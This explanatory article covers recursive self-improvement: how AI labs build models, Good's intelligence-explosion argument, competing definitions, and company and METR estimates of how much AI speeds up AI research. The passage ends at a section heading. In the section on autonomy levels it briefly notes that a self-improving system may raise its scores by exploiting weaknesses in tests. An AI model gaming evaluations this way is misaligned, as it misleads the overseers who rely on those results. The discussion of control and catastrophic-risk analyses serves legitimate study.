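# Recursive self-improvement: AI systems that build their successors, and the human role in AI development

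## What does it mean for an AI system to build its successor?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which in turn contribute more. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and by 2026 it was part of the plans of the leading AI companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all delegating parts of their model development to their own models, though the companies did not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times).

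A successor, in this setting, is the next and more capable model, which a laboratory produces through a new round of research and training.

### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing them by hand.

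Engineers start by gathering text, code, images and other material from the web, licensed archives and, increasingly, the output of earlier models. They remove duplicates and low-quality material and decide how much of each kind to keep. Meanwhile, researchers choose the network's architecture (nearly always a variant of the Transformer), its size, the rule by which training adjusts its weights, and many smaller settings.

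Testing these choices in full-sized training runs would cost too much, so researchers train many small models, change one thing at a time, and look for changes whose benefit lasts as the models grow. They extrapolate with scaling laws, fitted curves that relate computing power to performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that these curves are highly predictive over a limited range, but they point to cases where simple ones break down. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so somebody has to judge which results from small models to trust.

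The large training run comes next. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text across the whole dataset. The run can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers monitor it throughout because machines fail and training can become unstable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Later training, usually called post-training, turns it into a product. The laboratory trains the model on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. It also gives the model tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and rewards successful attempts.

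Developers evaluate the model during the later stages and use the results to help decide whether to release it. Testers run it on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and compare it with its predecessor. People debating self-improvement often cite two summary measures. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Developers then use the weaknesses found in testing to guide new data and experiments, and the next round begins.

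All of this together is AI research and development, or AI R&D. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide it into engineering, which includes writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training, and research, which includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and finding the next idea. Research depends heavily on "research taste", the field's term for judgement about which problems matter, which experiments to run, which results to trust and when to stop. Full automation of AI R&D would mean that AI systems did all of the engineering and research for the next model. When automation is only partial, people speak of uplift, which is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it.

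### Three uses of computing power, and algorithmic efficiency

AI laboratories use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. They use training compute to train the model they eventually release, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run trained models, whether to answer customers or to work on the laboratory's own research.

A model's final training run may use less compute than the rest of its research and development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The other 90 per cent was experimental in a broad sense, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models. They found no data on how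 much inference compute laboratories spend on research. This gap matters because when AI agents do the research, more inference compute allows more copies of the model to work, or each copy to work for longer.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a simple benchmark. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match it at predicting text by a factor of 700, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect are higher, at about 3 times a year for the large initial training run alone and 3.5 to 10 times a year for the whole training process. The rate also seems to differ between small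 models and frontier ones.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply with gains in hardware. Genewein and colleagues assume that each year chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as equivalent to more chips running the old ones.

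Most accounts of self-improvement focus on algorithmic efficiency because a sufficiently capable model might both think of a better training method and run the experiments needed to confirm that it works. Adding more chips, by contrast, requires factories, power stations and money.

### Why "self" misleads

The phrase suggests a program that rewrites its own source code to make itself smarter. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a program, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its code if it first proves that the change is beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the strictest mathematical version of the idea.

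Current models cannot directly rewrite themselves to become more intelligent, because their abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody knows how to edit for that purpose. A model can instead do the work of an AI laboratory, such as writing training code, cleaning data, running small experiments and using the results to propose the next one. This work produces a different model with its own weights and leaves the old model unchanged. Where a Gödel machine must prove that a change is an improvement, this process tests the change with a trial run.

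*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, treats recursive improvement as a feedback process in technological development that can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the whole system of AI R&D rather than an isolated agent. On this view, any self-improvement would be that of the whole laboratory, including its staff and chips.

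A program that edits itself might do so in seconds, while a laboratory's development loop takes as long and costs as much as its experiments and training runs. People also have roles throughout that loop, and they can give up some while keeping others.

A good deal of recent work uses "recursive self-improvement" for something smaller still. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an existing model write control code for a simulated two-armed robot, try it out, and revise it until it passed a test on table layouts the model had not seen. They call this recursive self-improvement at the level of skills, but specify that "The recursion is over the artifact, not over the author." The model's weights, prompts and tools never changed, so a loop like this does not produce a successor, though it may be useful. For five of the seven skills that passed, the first draft already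 met the targets, so most of the successes involved little recursion of any kind.

### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting dramatic results from AI systems that build their successors comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Much of the paper concerns meaning, recall and the organisation of neurons. Good was not pessimistic about ultraintelligent machines, and he opened the paper by saying that humanity's survival depends on building one early. His famous argument takes up only a few lines, and its steps are as follows.

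1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. He added a condition, which quotations often leave out, that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

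Step 3 follows from the definitions, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. Suppose the first machine designs one that is better by 10 points on some scale, that machine designs one better by another 5, the next gain is 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good took for granted that each improvement leaves the next one no harder to make. A weaker assumption might be enough, since difficulty could rise as long as the designers' ability rose faster, but he would still need to argue for it. Whether it holds depends on facts about research, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

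Cunningham and colleagues make the same diagnosis in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls this effect "frontier hardness", the decline in the productivity of further work as capability advances. Cunningham and colleagues also identify a separate gap between designing a better machine and having one. Even a superb designer can progress only as fast as the necessary chips, data or experimental results arrive.

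Good's argument also starts at a later stage of AI development than the present debate, with a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task. Current models fall well short of that but already write code for their successors, so the question in 2026 is how this partial contribution affects the pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues expect full automation to have the largest effect, but think a milder form, in which models create or select training data for later models, is plausibly under way.

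### The term and its rival definitions

Good spoke of an intelligence explosion but did not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", whose origin is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with popularising it and plausibly with coining it, in work of 2001 and 2008. Yudkowsky early on described the idea in terms of "seed AI", a first system from which better ones would grow. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, he reserved the term for improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. Getting better at chess would not qualify, but getting better at designing training runs could, because that gain can lead to further gains. The older picture of a program working on its own code persisted for a long time, and it still appears in the title of *From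 Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015).

People have since come to use the term in different ways. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, surveyed these uses in a note for METR. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models get better. People disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

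Some people say an AI system builds its successor if it contributes any amount of the work. The note places the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk of xAI in this group. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that on this grounded view the process has gone on for years, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Musk said in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automatic.

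Others reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to change the shape of the growth curve. The METR note cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who uses the term only for growth faster than exponential.

Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and they say Anthropic has not reached that point. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported Clark's concrete example, in which each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, would build the next.

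Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a stricter standard. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), he argued that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. By that standard, even a laboratory without researchers would fall short, because other people would still make its chips.

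These definitions give different answers for the same laboratory on the same day in 2026. It is engaged in recursive self-improvement if any feedback counts, but not if full autonomy is required. On the acceleration test, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the feedback is still too weak, though strengthening. A headline announcing the arrival of recursive self-improvement therefore conveys very little unless we know which sense is meant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* handles this sensibly by keeping the plain term for a loop in which each cycle adds to the capacity for further improvement, calling the stronger possibility "autonomous" recursive self-improvement, and requiring anyone who claims the latter to specify how much people still do, and where.

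### Feedback, automatability, acceleration, explosion

Cunningham and colleagues gave up using the term in a technical sense and defined four narrower ones, which the public discussion often runs together.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. This is the least demanding of the four, and most technologies satisfy it. For example, engineers use computers to design computers, but that doesn't imply that computers will soon be designed without engineers.

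AI R&D is automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. This definition covers only ability. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs long after AI could do the work.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year and the staff of the leading laboratories two to three times. Because these inputs are growing, faster progress alone is little evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Economists separate the influences using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with other inputs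 held fixed. If a 1 per cent rise in a model's capability raised the rate of algorithmic improvement by half a per cent, the elasticity would be 0.5. Whether the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around it.

Neither automation nor acceleration guarantees the other. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than its AI researchers got better at finding them, while a laboratory with a fixed human staff could see progress accelerate if AI made those people more productive each year.

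An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. This requires more than accelerating growth. Suppose some measure of capability takes 12 months to double. If every later doubling also takes 12 months, growth is exponential but does not accelerate in the sense used here, because the percentage growth rate stays the same. If the doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months, growth keeps accelerating, but capability never reaches infinity because the intervals add up to an unlimited span of time. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 24 months, so capability goes to infinity at the end of the second year.

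No physical quantity becomes infinite by a finite date. Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite systems, frictions typically slow growth well before the date when the equation reaches infinity, producing an S-curve. The strict sense of "intelligence explosion" therefore describes an equation and is useful for classifying models of growth. In common use, the term means a very rapid and large rise in capability, which could still be enormous even if it later levelled off. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them, and forecasters disagree about its length more than about almost anything else.

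### Five levels of autonomy

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan et al., 2026) treats the definition as a matter of degree, sorting systems into five levels by how much of the improvement process they control. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other Chinese institutions posted the paper in September 2026. It had not been peer reviewed.

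CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes five levels of self-improvement. At the first, the AI only carries out improvement procedures that human engineers have designed. At the second, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At the third, it also determines what new information or experience it needs. At the fourth, it adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it persistently refines the methods by which AI gets better. Duan and colleagues also require that gains last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, which rules out many smaller loops, such as a chatbot correcting its own answer. Bai and colleagues place their robot-skill loop at the first three levels and do not claim that it reaches the fifth.

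The levels rank autonomy rather than power or speed. A system might revise its own methods of improvement without help and make them worse. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Duan and colleagues distinguish a "structural" level 5, where later rounds inherit and reuse the changes to the method, from an "effective" level 5, where independent assessment shows that successors have become better on comparable budgets. The effective version is much harder to establish, because a system may also raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. Duan and colleagues also concede that the process is pointless if building and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth.

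The paper gives no dates, but it predicts that software engineering will move up the levels more easily than robotics or scientific discovery. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, doubted that anyone would notice the moment in the paper's title. She told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so "there may never be an obvious 'last' model built by humans".

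## How much of the work of building AI models is now done by AI?

By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. By August, according to Anthropic, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, though people still took part in all the work Anthropic measured. OpenAI publishes different figures, which also show researchers handing longer tasks to agents, which are models that can run programs, read the results and choose the next step by themselves.

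Nearly all of these figures come from the companies, and they measure very different things. An AI system could write most of the code and still do well under half of the work. It could also do most of the work without making the next model arrive much sooner. Recursive self-improvement depends on AI's effect on the next model, which is the hardest of these to measure.

### Code

In May 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80 per cent of the lines of code merged into the company's shared production codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code itself instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to copy. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80 per cent a cautious figure because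 its tools miss some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code was generated by other software.

Engineers are also merging much more code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached 8 times the 2024 level. (Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include the start of the rise.) Most of the increase came in 2026. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts the figure at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two Anthropic economists and two outside researchers later found that engineers were making about five times as many commits, or saved sets of changes, as six months earlier, but added that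 more code is not necessarily better.

The 80 per cent is the share of code merged now that Anthropic credits to Claude, not the share of engineers' old work that Claude has taken over. If an engineer now merges 8 lines for every line in 2024, the fifth not credited to Claude could be as much as 1.6 lines, more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers have not started typing more. Some of the uncredited lines came from Claude or other software, and much of the new code is work that nobody would have done before. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so in practice no person would have done it.

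Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company does not reward employees for lines of code, so employees have little reason to pad their output, though an agent may still write long code for a simple job. Employees disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

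Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes what engineers ask of it. A second instance of Claude reads the record of each session and marks it as a success if the first clearly completed the task without correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what an answer would look like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

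A model that grades the work of another model in its family may miss the same errors. Engineers also choose which problems to give the agent, and those choices presumably change as they learn what it does well. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can raise or lower the success rate in the short term. A rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the exact success rate is less certain than the fact that it rose.

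### The share of research that Claude leads

Code is only part of AI R&D. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a wider measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 collaborates with people and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A person still chooses the task, and the AI leads only in deciding how to carry it out. At AL5, AI would notice a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

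Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It worked as a closely directed collaborator (AL3) on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the work in August, since more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

Anthropic made the index by having its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. This has the same weakness as having Claude judge coding sessions, and the ratings also depend on what people wrote down. A stepped scale can also exaggerate change. If Claude's typical contribution to a task moved from slightly below the threshold for AL4 to slightly above it, the index would count the whole task as newly led by AI, even though little had changed. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators, working inside the company, check measures of this kind.

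Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to a study of Anthropic's workforce covered by NDTV, agents' combined working hours passed those of people in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in the same study, these agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval, which is a good reason not to treat them as extra staff. The proportion of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, so part of the additional activity is the work of managing AI.

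### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that, with people directing it, can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

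OpenAI based the claim on a range of data about how its research organisation uses agents, not on a single test with a pass mark, and warned that its methods were preliminary. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

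OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that they used its coding agent, Codex, more heavily as the number rose, but that the computing power available to them also grew a lot over the same period, so either could explain the increase.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Excluding cases with unclear outcomes, success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group. OpenAI's definition of an AI intern allows for human direction, so these interventions don't contradict it. However, the definition also includes tasks that take several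 days, and the agents evidently need considerable attention even on tasks that would take a person a working day or less.

These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 76 per cent. Anthropic does not count a session as a success if it needed correction, while OpenAI includes such sessions and reports the interventions separately.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI R&D: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.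 OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts are a poor guide to importance, because the decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence. But this result is consistent with the company's statement that people still set the priorities, judge the ideas and decide what to scale up.

### What staff believe and what trials find

Employees at AI laboratories generally believe AI has made them several times as productive. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic finds the general picture plausible but expects the true number was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not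 have thought hard about the question.

By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR, which collected the estimates through informal Slack polls and interviews, considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

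METR's distrust of self-reports goes back to a trial it ran in early 2025 with 16 open-source programmers. For each of their tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The slowdown is now out of date, since the models are several generations old and the programmers were partly new to the tools. The error of 40 percentage points is still a useful warning, because stronger models don't make people better at estimating how much they would have done without AI.

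A repeat of the trial in late 2025 found an average speed-up of about 6 per cent, but METR (2026) thinks this probably understates the benefit. More programmers now refused to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. Better tools make it harder to run randomised trials, which are the best available protection against wishful thinking.

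METR has since relied more on careful questioning. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about AI's effect on the speed of their work and on its value. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. On the three questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

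Even these lower numbers may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating. The sample was also limited, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and 37 per cent of respondents were academics or doctoral students, whose work differs from that of a frontier laboratory. In favour of the results, respondents were fairly consistent across questions, and the median participant said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month, though METR gives the salary answer little weight.

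A smaller METR exercise suggests how the very high figures arise. In January 2026, METR (2026) analysed the records of seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code had sped up the tasks they used it for by factors of about 1.5 to 13. The staff chose which tasks to give the agent, and probably chose ones that suited it. The author treats the numbers as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

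### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Kwa has worked out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code might mean for its research. His model starts from the fact that coding is one part of a researcher's job. The rest is thinking, writing, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, total output is

output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, and code rises by a factor of M, output rises by M^β. With β at one half, which Kwa considers roughly the middle of reasonable opinion, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research output.

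Code may be a poor substitute for the other parts of the job, so a researcher with eight times the code but no extra ideas might gain very little. Kwa replies that this barely changes the estimate of total uplift, because researchers would change how they spend their time. If code substitutes poorly for other work, they should have moved time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code implies a very large speed-up per hour, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. If code substitutes well, they should have moved time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same rise.

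| How well code substitutes for other research work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The stability is partly luck, because the mathematics is least sensitive to this assumption when the amount of code has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. It also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Kwa doubts that they always do, since writing code with an agent can be more fun than the alternatives.

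Other adjustments lower the estimate. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks with AI as without it, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is inflated by that much, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work and a project's entire statistical method redone for one sanity check. But AI probably also helps with work other than coding, and a modest gain of 1.3 times there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

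Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times for the average researcher. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because research needs computing power as well as labour, and agents do not create more chips. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of R&D is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 1 per cent more effective labour speeds up R&D by about 0.55 per cent. An uplift of 2.8 times per researcher therefore makes R&D only 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa's preferred 2.5 gives about 1.7. To double the pace of R&D, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are guesses, but progress will still speed up by less than researchers do as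 long as experiments need chips.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as making two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely.

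In April 2026, the company wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling and lay mainly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. In September, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it still found no sustained doubling, but its estimate of the speed-up had reached at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

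METR was unconvinced by some of the reasoning behind these judgements. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) argued that the staff survey the company cited was too small and too loosely framed to be of much use. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before full automation. Anthropic maintained in August that its models had not reached the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

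That review came out of a much larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to unreleased models' scores and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

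METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have been gaining 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

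The result depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods give a speedup of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability. And if progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration.

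Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not have caused all of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thinks that other factors probably contributed to the jump in late 2025 but cannot explain why the faster pace has lasted. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, that would put AI's own effect at about 1.7 times, a little under a doubling, though the upper part of METR's range would put it well above one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

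Outsiders cannot determine how much AI contributes to Anthropic's research, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. He acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. The staff METR interviewed gave a similar account, saying that R&D advances mainly with AI's assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions.

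Anthropic changed its official position within days, announcing on 10 November, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, that it had met the threshold. According to the explanation quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since the card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

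## What happens when AI agents do AI research on their own?

Figures from inside the laboratories combine the work of people and AI, so they can't show how far agents would get alone. Several groups have tested this directly by giving agents a research task, leaving them to work for hours or days, and in most cases comparing the results with what people had achieved. The agents did much worse in experiments where experts had to read and judge the finished work than in those where a program could score every attempt.

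### Making training code run faster

Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

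The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so this result does not mean that Claude could train a frontier model 52 times as fast. Removing all the unnecessary work from a program makes it 50 times as fast if that work took up 98 per cent of the running time, but only 1.11 times as fast if it took up 10 per cent. Large training runs are expensive, so laboratories have presumably already removed the worst waste from their own code.

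For this reason, Anthropic puts more weight on comparisons within the task, between successive models and between Claude and a person. The gap between 3 and 52 is good evidence that the models became much better at this sort of work within a year. The comparison with a person is weaker evidence, because the human figure covers a working day at most and a person with a week would probably get further. That comparison also leaves out what each approach costs.

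### What a dollar buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

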